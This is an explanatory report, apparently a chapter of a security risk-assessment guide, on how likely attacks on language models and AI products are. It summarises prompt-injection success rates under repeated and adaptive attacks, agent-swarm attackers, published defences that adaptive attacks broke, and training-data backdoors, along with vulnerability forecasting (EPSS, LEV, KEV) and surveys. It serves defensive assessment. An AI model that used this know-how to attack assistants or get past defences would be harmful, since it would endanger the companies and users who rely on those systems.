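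The best-known prices for attacks on language models are for copying a small part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 in queries. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then widely used, would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. These prices are a poor guide to the cost of copying a whole model's abilities, which depends on how many tasks the copy has to do well.

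### Repeated attempts

Most tests of prompt injection and jailbreaks report a success rate per attempt. To find the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds, an assessor can generalise the earlier calculation for twenty emails to the mailbox assistant. If each attempt works with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

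An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Attackers will average one success each, but some will have two or more and 37% will have none.

The formula can convert a success rate into the number of attempts an attacker would need. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The overall success rate was about 3%, with a range from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (newer models have since replaced both). If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 139 of them for an even chance of success against Claude but only 8 against Gemini. Sending 139 emails costs a fraudster almost nothing, but it gives the target company far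 more chances to notice the attack than sending 8 would.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. The technology news site VentureBeat reported results from the *system card* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's document describing the model's safety tests. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate would give a 99.7% chance of success after 30 attempts.

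The formula can overestimate an attacker's success when some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose half of a model's tasks are impossible to attack and each attempt on the other half works 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, from which the formula predicts that 100 attempts on each task will succeed at least once on 63% of tasks. The actual figure is 43%, and more attempts could never raise it above 50%. The formula can also overestimate success when the attacker sends many similar prompts.

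Learning pushes the other way. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work together to attack a model in 100 simulated tasks. The agents saw the result of each attempt, shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per task. Against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the study, they succeeded on 13% of tasks within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a model that lost 13% of tasks after 150 attempts would lose only 26% after 320. (Some of the difference could be chance, and a constant rate fits the results for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost exactly.)

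The effect was clearer when the agents could carry lessons from one task to the next. Attackers based on Gemini 4 Argon, starting without any stored strategies, beat Gemini 3.8 Flash on 95% of tasks within 150 attempts when they kept a record of what had worked, and on 65% when they did not. By the same logic, a fraudster who has already attacked fifty similar assistants is more dangerous to the next company than a beginner is.

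Success also depends on the attacker's model. Attackers based on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash beat Gemini 3.8 Flash on 24% of tasks within 150 attempts, while those based on Gemini 4 Argon beat it on 66%. An unchanged model can therefore become easier to exploit as attackers get access to better models. These results do not translate directly into risk, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's external defences and asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model that follows an instruction to book a tutor might still refuse to send someone's files to a stranger.

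Published success rates can also measure different things. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, quotes a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of attempts succeed and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is 56%. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeds, that chance is 0.41%. An assessor has to know which rate was measured before using the figure.

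For jailbreaks that take skill to find, hours of work can be a better measure of effort than the number of attempts. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to make attacks harder and costlier, since no model is completely immune. The UK AI Security Institute measured progress of this kind in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) by comparing how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, in two models released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, they took about 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than 7 hours with the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

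Seven hours of expert work would put off someone who is just curious, but not a criminal group with a use for the answers. It is also the time needed to find a jailbreak, not to use one that someone else has published.

Developers more often publish refusal rates. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusal rates do not measure how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

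### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test replays existing attacks, often written for a different model. An adaptive attacker reads the target's replies and revises the next attempt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that this can reveal where a defence fails. Fixed tests therefore tend to make a system look harder to exploit than it is.

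In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their methods included automated search, a model trained by trial and error, and a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but in these tests most failed over 90% of the time.

One of the defences, Spotlighting, marks the text that the model should trust. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to resist examples of injections, and its failure rate rose from 2% under fixed attacks to 96% under adaptive ones. PIGuard, a separate model that screens text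 for attacks, did somewhat better, failing 71% of the time.

Attackers did better when they knew how a defence worked, but they often succeeded without knowing. MELON, another of the defences, runs a task twice and looks for suspicious actions that appear both times. Automated search beat it 76% of the time without being told how it worked and 95% of the time with a full description, so keeping the design secret gave only modest protection. Similarly, Kurakin and colleagues found that letting attackers read the target's reasoning raised their success against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 27% to 39% of tasks.

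On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. The contestants were a large group competing for $20,000 in prizes, so their success is weak evidence of what one person could do in an afternoon. Nasr and colleagues also gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. Their results show what a determined attacker with good feedback might achieve. The fraudster who emails the mailbox assistant gets much less feedback, because staff read each draft before replying.

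An assessor can use both kinds of test if the likely attackers differ. Suppose 90% of the people who attack an assistant paste in text they found online, which works 1% of the time, and 10% adapt their attacks, which works 95% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 10%. The fixed test alone would understate this rate by a factor of ten, even though it matches how most attackers behave.

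Later studies support the main finding but suggest that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest attacks of each type on several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than the ones Nasr and colleagues found, though the two studies used different models, defences and attackers.

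Newer models resist old attacks very well. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's contest work on recent Gemini models, yet their own attack agents succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon on 34% of tasks. The two tests asked for different kinds of action, so not all of the gap is due to adaptation, but a success rate below 1% for old attacks does not mean that new ones will fail.

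An adaptive test can also mislead if the attacker is too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, tried an automated attack that learns from its successes. The attack never succeeded against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not present this as evidence of security, because a better attacker might have found a way in. A company that hires testers should ask what they tried and for how long before it relies on a report of no successful attacks.

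*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a risk-assessment tool with a database of attack success rates from earlier research. The tool looks up attacks carried out under conditions similar to those of the system being assessed. This is better than applying one laboratory figure to every system, but the estimates will be too low if the matching studies used only fixed attacks.

Defences that do not depend on the model's judgement may work best against adaptive attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.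 If those attacks were independent, the filter's failure rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, but attacks that build on one another provide weaker evidence.

A filter works well when developers can specify exactly what it should look for, such as a password. The mailbox company cannot list every harmful reply in advance, but it can write the order-lookup code to return only orders linked to the sender's verified address. Then no wording of the email will get the assistant to reveal anyone else's orders.

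## Forecasting exploitation of the software around a model

Code outside the model can enforce limits that the model cannot, but it has flaws too. The mailbox assistant runs on an inference server (the program that loads the model and returns its answers), an agent framework that connects the model to the mail and order systems, and dozens of libraries. A publicly known flaw in one of these normally gets a CVE. Attackers have tried to exploit thousands of CVEs, so analysts have enough data to forecast which ones attackers will try next.

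Many of the flaws are familiar from other software. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) examined 854 machine-learning code repositories. The most common problems included inputs that crash a program and inputs that overflow its memory. Flaws clustered in certain libraries and model hubs (sites for sharing trained models) that lacked an effective way to track problems and pass on fixes. A company may therefore keep running a flawed library long after the library's developers have fixed it.

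Forecasting matters because attackers exploit few vulnerabilities. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites research that found evidence of exploitation for only 5% of vulnerabilities, while companies fix about 16% of theirs each month. At that rate, companies could deal with all the dangerous ones if they could identify them.

### How EPSS produces a probability

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors will detect someone trying to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new scores daily for free, and the company Empirical Security builds the model that produces them.

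EPSS's inputs for each flaw include whether an attacker can exploit it remotely, whether it lets them run their own code, which product it affects and whether anyone has published exploit code. The first version used 16 variables so that it would fit in a spreadsheet, and the third used about 1,500. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the fourth added mentions of flaws from hundreds of websites.

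The model learns from records of past exploitation, which security-monitoring companies supply from sensors on their customers' networks. These sensors detect attempts to exploit around 12,000 CVEs a month. The model is a large collection of decision trees, each of which corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. It learns which combinations of inputs tend to precede exploitation and applies those patterns to every CVE.

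EPSS counts even failed attempts as exploitation, so its score is closer to the likelihood of an attempt than to an overall likelihood. The attempt can be against anyone whose network the sensors cover.

EPSS does not use past exploitation of a CVE as an input. Its sensor records can confirm that attackers have tried a CVE but cannot rule it out. When the developers added this history as an input, the model gave very low scores to every CVE without a recorded attack, which made it useless for identifying new targets. EPSS scores can therefore be too low for flaws that attackers already use, and the maintainers tell users to rely on direct evidence of exploitation where they have it.

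Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, reports a score of 0.00018, or about 1 in 5,600, for CVE-2026-23099. EPSS also gives a percentile, which for this CVE was 4.5, so about 95% of CVEs had a higher score. The two numbers are easy to confuse. A CVE at the 90th percentile ranks above most others but may still be unlikely to be attacked.

A probability is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the event happens. Attackers should try to exploit about one in ten of the CVEs that score 10% within 30 days of scoring. A company can also add up calibrated scores. If it has 2,000 unfixed CVEs at 0.2% each, every one looks negligible, but the company should expect attackers somewhere to try to exploit about four of them in the next 30 days.

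### How accurate the forecasts are

EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and scores every published CVE, more than 318,000 in total. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May 2026. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random guessing about 0.025.

Empirical Security says a model scores higher on the measure when it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above those that pose no real threat. This description fits *average precision*, a standard measure of ranking. To calculate it, an analyst goes down the list from the highest score, notes at each exploited CVE what share of the CVEs so far were exploited, and averages these shares.

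Suppose attackers exploited two of the five CVEs in a list. If those two come first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. If they come fourth and fifth, the shares are 1/4 and 2/5, and the average is 0.33. For a long list in random order, the average is roughly the share of all its CVEs that were exploited, so 0.025 would mean attackers exploited about one in 40.

The new score is 23% higher than the old one, but this does not mean that version 5 catches 23% more of the exploited flaws. The score also doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the flaws, which would stay the same if every probability were halved. Empirical Security says it also improved calibration but gives no figure. The ranking figures come from the model's builders, who also sell services based on it.

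For version 4 of EPSS, Empirical Security published a comparison that is easier to relate to a security team's work. It used about 239,000 CVEs to compare EPSS with the common rule of fixing every vulnerability that scores 7 or more on CVSS, the severity scale.

| Rule | Share of all CVEs to fix | Share of exploited CVEs covered | Share of fixes that dealt with an exploited CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
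| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS, set for similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

The CVSS rule requires about 121,000 fixes and the EPSS rule about 14,000, but both miss about a quarter of the exploited flaws. The comparison is probably biased towards EPSS, because its developers trained it to predict the same kind of sensor data they used to judge the result. If the sensors cannot recognise attacks on a new agent framework, flaws in that framework will count as unexploited in both training and testing.

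### Flaws that attackers already use

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of *known exploited vulnerabilities* (KEV). To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, evidence of exploitation, relevance to US government systems or critical infrastructure, and an available remedy, such as a patch or workaround. US federal agencies must deal with each listed flaw by a deadline, usually within two weeks.

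In December 2024, the catalogue held 1,228 entries, or about 0.5% of all CVEs. A vulnerability's absence from it is weak evidence of safety. Talos, Cisco's research arm, calls the catalogue conservative and points out that it reflects what US federal bodies can see. A European company might face attacks that CISA never hears about.

Mell and Spring proposed a measure to help find what such lists leave out. Their *likely exploited vulnerabilities* measure (LEV), which NIST published, estimates the probability that sensors have already detected exploitation of a CVE. It combines the EPSS scores from the start of each 30-day period since the CVE first received one:

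LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the EPSS score for period *i*, reduced in proportion if the last period is shorter than 30 days. This is the formula for repeated attempts at a prompt injection, with months in place of emails. In one of Mell and Spring's examples, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 16%, but its scores over 20 periods gave a LEV of 70%.

Mell and Spring treat the result as a lower bound, because attackers who have used a flaw once are likely to use it again and EPSS doesn't account for this. But leaving out past exploitation can also make the result far too high. Suppose EPSS gives each of 100 CVEs a score of 10% every month, and attackers exploit the same ten every month and never touch the other 90. The scores are perfectly calibrated. But after 12 months, the formula gives every CVE a LEV of 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, which implies that attackers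 have exploited about 72 of them, when they have exploited only ten.

An assessor who converts a 30-day EPSS score into a yearly likelihood in this way can make the same mistake. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the formula could amplify errors if it wrongly assumes independence, and that nobody knows its margin of error. They found several hundred CVEs with a LEV of almost 1, many of them missing from the lists of exploited flaws they checked. Some may be missing because the lists are incomplete, but the formula may have overestimated the likelihood for others. LEV is therefore better for choosing which flaws to investigate than for estimating a probability.

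To set priorities, Mell and Spring suggest taking the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, the LEV, and 1 if the flaw is in the catalogue. The result is no longer a forecast for the next 30 days, because it also covers past exploitation.

### One flaw in an AI product

Suppose the company built its assistant with Langflow, an open-source tool for assembling AI agents. A flaw in Langflow, catalogued as CVE-2025-3248 in April 2025, let anyone who could reach the server take it over. Langflow's feature for checking user-submitted code did not require a login and could run some of that code during the check. Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw.

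The attack works over a network, has low complexity, and needs no account or help from a user. It also gives the attacker full control of the server, so its CVSS 3.1 score is 9.8.

EPSS adds a forecast that can change daily. Its inputs include the fact that the flaw allows remote attacks and lets attackers run code. Suppose the score was 20% when the CVE came out. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 5 May 2025, about four weeks later, so attackers had begun using it within roughly the forecast period. That would not make 20% a bad forecast, since one in five flaws with that score should be exploited in that period.

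Once the flaw was in the catalogue, Mell and Spring's rule would raise its number to 1, which means only that attackers have exploited it somewhere. If the company runs version 1.3.0 or later, the likelihood that this attack succeeds is zero. If it runs an older version that anyone on the internet can reach, an attempt will probably work, and the company should treat the flaw as an emergency.

Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* stresses that EPSS has no information about which systems an organisation runs, which of them outsiders can reach or what defences are in place. Empirical Security sells models that use such information, so it has an interest in the argument, but the Langflow example supports it. The company in that example can settle the most important questions by checking a version number and a firewall rule.

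### When attackers use AI

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and warned that models would soon find vast numbers of old bugs and turn them into working exploits. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) tells security teams to patch everything in CISA's catalogue immediately, then everything above an EPSS threshold of their choice.

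Installing patches quickly matters because a patch shows attackers what was wrong. They can use an AI model to compare the old and new code and work out how to attack anyone who has not yet updated. Anthropic says exploits can appear within hours of a patch and recommends updating internet-facing software within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* suggests an EPSS threshold of 0.088 and reports that a filter combining this threshold with the catalogue and CVSS covers 85.6% of exploited vulnerabilities while cutting urgent work by about 95%. Teams should recheck any such threshold when a new version of EPSS comes out, since the same number may select a different set of flaws.

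AI could make EPSS less accurate because the model relies partly on published exploit code, which will predict attacks less well if attackers can write their own exploits in private. A 30-day forecast is also less useful if the attack comes on the first day. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*, some security leaders already consider EPSS obsolete because it relies on lagging data. Empirical Security says it trained version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", but a model can only learn from past attacks.

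It isn't obvious whether the typical EPSS score should rise or fall. If AI tools find ten times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the average flaw is a tenth as likely to be exploited. If AI also makes exploits easier to write, attackers may exploit many more flaws. EPSS could still rank flaws well even if its probabilities no longer match the true exploitation rates, so users should check its calibration separately.

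### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, show how hard it is to judge such threats. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so they remained unfixed. The bugs had been judged harmless and the code had not changed, but in 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working exploits.

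*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit a PHP flaw to 17 October, four days before PHP's maintainers released a fix on 21 October. EPSS gives no warning of such attacks if the flaw has no published CVE when they begin.

*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked so far. By EPSS's definition, attackers were already exploiting the flaws on a large scale. In terms of the likelihood formula, an attempt was close to certain but unlikely to succeed.

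Stronger evidence followed within days. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity found attackers had run commands on decoy servers. CISA added both flaws to its catalogue on 26 October and gave agencies until that Thursday to act. But the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a report linking the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency, because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

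The feared mass exploitation had not appeared by 26 October, and Whittaker still knew of none on 30 October. Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote in late October that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

The lack of mass attacks does not prove that the warnings were wrong. Large web hosts received fixes before the public announcement, and the flaws were difficult to exploit. Either could explain why mass attacks didn't occur, but defenders can arrange only the early fixes. The case is also weak evidence of how quickly attackers usually move, since a leak or an independent discovery may have given some of them a head start.

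### Why model weaknesses have no forecast

EPSS depends on hundreds of thousands of separately numbered software flaws and on records of which ones attackers have tried to exploit. Nobody has comparable data for weaknesses in AI models themselves.

One obstacle is the lack of an agreed identifier. The CERT Coordination Center's note on gradient descent covers a vast range of systems in a single entry, and a forecasting model cannot learn much from one entry. Some flaws in particular AI products do get their own identifiers. In 2025, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email leak company data. But such a CVE covers only one attack route through one product. After the fix, a differently worded email might still mislead Copilot and get the data out another way.

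Nobody knows how many systems each weakness affects, either. Researchers can scan the internet for exposed Langflow servers and often work out which version they run, but they cannot scan for assistants that read outsiders' emails and have permission to send replies. Without knowing how many systems are affected, a count of attacks is a poor guide to the risk to any one of them. Fifty attacks a year would be alarming if there were 100 such assistants, but much less so if there were a million.

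Prompt injections are also harder to monitor than software exploits. Network sensors recognise many software exploits by fixed patterns. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes one attack tool that put a recognisable label in every request it sent. A prompt injection can consist of ordinary sentences, and the attacker can reword them indefinitely. A successful injection may only make the assistant send an email, which it also does in normal use. A filter can catch some injections, but its logs won't include the ones it misses.

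Finally, many model weaknesses have no patch date. A flaw with no remedy cannot enter CISA's catalogue, however often attackers use it. Patches also help forecasters. Old software flaws matter less as people update or stop using the product, and EPSS scores for most of them eventually fall towards zero. But a weakness in the learning method can carry over to each new model. The provider of a hosted model may also change it without telling customers, so an attack may stop working and later work again.

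Large AI providers could supply some of the missing data, since they handle requests for many customers. They could agree on names for the main types of attack and publish how many attempts they detect per million requests, with separate figures for assistants that can send messages and assistants that can only answer questions. The company could then at least see whether assistants like its own attract more attacks than others.

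## What recorded attacks say about likelihood

Without counts from providers, an assessor has to use studies of real attackers, surveys of the people who build models, and collections of incidents to estimate how often people attack AI models. Most of this evidence suggests that the attacks researchers study are rare in practice. But much of it predates the widespread use of language-model agents, and many defenders would not notice an attack.

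### How real attackers get past classifiers

Many evasion attacks in research use *gradients*, which measure how much each small change to an input would shift the model's answer. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether attackers outside research use them too. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident involving gradients or adversarial inputs made with them.

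Apruzzese and colleagues then looked at attacks on a working product. A security company gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

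This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker who computes gradients could try to make a page that the detector accepts with high confidence, which the experts would never see. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

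The other two case studies help explain why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. A spammer has to do more than fool the neural network, and gets little feedback because the verdict depends on several layers and is delayed.

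The third case was a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team was the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team the first, so using fewer queries may have taken more human time. Researchers rarely measure that time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

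In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy repeated the point that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past an intrusion detector. They consider it more practical for attackers to change traffic blindly, which requires no queries to the model or knowledge of it.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), however, argues that phishers are already adapting to machine-learning detectors. An exact copy of a bank's login page is easy to catch by comparing images, so phishers use their knowledge of the trade to alter the copy. The two findings are compatible, because someone will almost certainly try to get past a phishing filter, though the chance that anyone will compute gradients to do it may be tiny. A risk assessment needs the probability of an attempt by any method, because the victim loses the same money either way.

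### What practitioners report

Surveys can find attacks that never reach the news. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with AI, and 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five described attacks on machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

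Even some of the five cases are doubtful. Three were described as evasion, but two of those were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third involved job applicants who flooded a system to improve their chances. One of the two poisoning cases was vague. In the other, workers hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they felt threatened by automation, a motive that an assessor looking only for outside hackers would miss.

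Leaving out the two vehicle cases gives 3 out of 139, or 2.2%. Adding all nine unclassifiable replies to the original five gives 14 out of 139, or 10.1%. The question covered experience from any time in the past, so neither figure is an annual likelihood.

The numbers may be low partly because outsiders cannot reach many models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about what people outside the company could access.

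| Access for outsiders | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot access the model or training data | 32.8% |
| No access to any of these | 25.1% |
| Can send inputs only | 7.4% |
| Other combinations | 9.6% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

The conditions for white-box evasion existed in 4.1% of cases and those for black-box evasion in 34.6%. Query limits ruled out some of the black-box attacks. Most of the published attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed at least 100 queries, and only about 29% of practitioners said their systems allowed that many.

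Attackers may be able to poison training data even when they can't access the final dataset. Only 6.6% of practitioners said outsiders could access their training data, but among those who kept the final dataset closed, about two-fifths took at least some of it from public sources, where an attacker could alter it before collection. Grosse and colleagues criticised researchers for assuming that attackers control 10% to 30% of the data. Later research found that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, so a much smaller share may be enough.

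The 2023 survey also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it probably missed many companies like the one with the mailbox assistant. It also provides little evidence about whether practitioners would notice an attack. Grosse and colleagues asked them to rate their chances of noticing one on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers clustered around 50 and contained too little information to use. Respondents may not have known. That would be consistent with *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), which reports from interviews at 28 organisations that most security engineers could not detect attacks on machine learning systems or respond to them.

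### Demonstrations and crimes

Lists of "real-world" attacks on AI often include attacks by researchers, who had permission or meant no harm. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed eight well-known cases and noted, for each, one or more of six possible reasons to doubt that it represented a serious threat.

| Objection | Number of cases | Cases |
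|---|---|---|
| The attacker had an easier way to get the same result | 1 | A sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition |
| The attack would not achieve a real attacker's goal | 4 | The hat; copying a translation model; fooling one part of a spam filter; fooling voice identification |
| The defender could largely prevent it without machine learning | 2 | Voice identification; a tax fraud in China |
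| It happened only in an academic setting | 3 | The hat; the translation model; voice identification |
| Academics attacked a realistic system without malice | 1 | The translation model |
| A third party found the problem and told the victim | 3 | The spam filter; malware disguised to fool a virus scanner; exposed face-recognition data |

The eighth case drew no objection, but it hardly counts as an attack on machine learning. In 2011, Google presented evidence that Microsoft's search engine was copying its results, which Microsoft denied. Raff and colleagues note that neither company needed machine learning for its part in this.

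The tax fraud was a real crime in which attackers stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to get past a face-recognition check, and then obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues object that fingerprints or in-person registration would have been safer. That is a reason to choose a different defence, but it does not make the attack less likely against organisations that use face recognition.

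Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. That makes sense for a paper about whether companies should pay for models that resist algorithmic attacks, but a likelihood estimate based on the remaining cases would miss the simple attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues found real attackers using.

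Raff and colleagues' point about easier alternatives is more useful to an assessor. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could probably edit the patient's record instead, with less work and the same result. The total risk to the patient is unchanged, but the attacker is unlikely to go through the model. In their 2025 version, they add that their judgements apply to the average company, and that an attack they call impractical may still be a realistic concern for a particular organisation.

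### What language models changed

The eight cases all date from 2021 or earlier, and the larger practitioner survey closed in July 2023. This evidence therefore largely predates language-model agents that read outside text and act on it.

The sceptics' reasoning gives grounds to expect attacks on such agents. Real attackers avoid gradient-based methods because these take expertise and access, while guessing takes little of either. Prompt injection is mostly guessing, since an attacker can reword an instruction that fails. Attackers' preference for simple tricks, which is reassuring for a classifier that only a specialist can fool, is therefore worrying for an assistant that anyone can email.

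Extraction has also become harder to dismiss since AI laboratories reported, in 2026, campaigns to extract their models' abilities through queries. Raff and colleagues had thought model theft unrealistic because a thief would find it easier to build a model than to steal one, giving the example of a translation service with more than 100 languages. The laboratories' reports are strong evidence that someone considers the most capable models worth copying. They give little indication of how common such campaigns are, because a laboratory can report only the ones it has detected.

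Prompt injection has occurred in real use as well as in tests, but an assessor needs to check who was responsible in each case. Researchers who make an assistant leak data and then tell its maker have shown that the attack can succeed, but not that criminals are trying it. The CVE for Microsoft's Copilot is evidence of this limited kind, since a company can assign a CVE to a flaw that nobody has used. An injection planted by someone with something to gain is evidence of an attempt even if it fails, but only a confirmed loss is evidence both that attackers are trying the attack and that it can succeed.

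A demonstrated attack that makes an AI agent send files to a stranger may depend on permissions that few companies grant. If so, it raises the estimated likelihood of success only for companies that grant them.

### Maturity levels in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE draws a similar distinction in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Since September 2025, MITRE has rated each technique in the catalogue by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels.

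| Level | Evidence | What an assessor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in research | It can succeed in some conditions |
| Demonstrated | It worked in an authorised mock attack or a demonstration on a realistic system | It can succeed on systems like those in use |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident | At least one person has tried it |

The levels describe the best available evidence, not how often attacks happen. A technique is "realized" whether one criminal has used it once or thousands use it every day. A "feasible" technique may also be in use unnoticed. As with the exploit maturity metric in CVSS, the evidence can come from any organisation, including one that faces very different attackers.

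Version 5.0.0 of the catalogue, from September 2025, had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.4.0. MITRE's release notes give totals like these without breaking them down by maturity, although users can now filter the catalogue by maturity level. Even an exact count of realized techniques would not give the number of attacks, because a single incident can provide evidence for several techniques.

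Growth in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue also does not measure growth in attacks, because more people looking for attacks will find more of them even if the number of attacks stays the same. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which 16 organisations, including Microsoft and several banks, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also switched to monthly releases.

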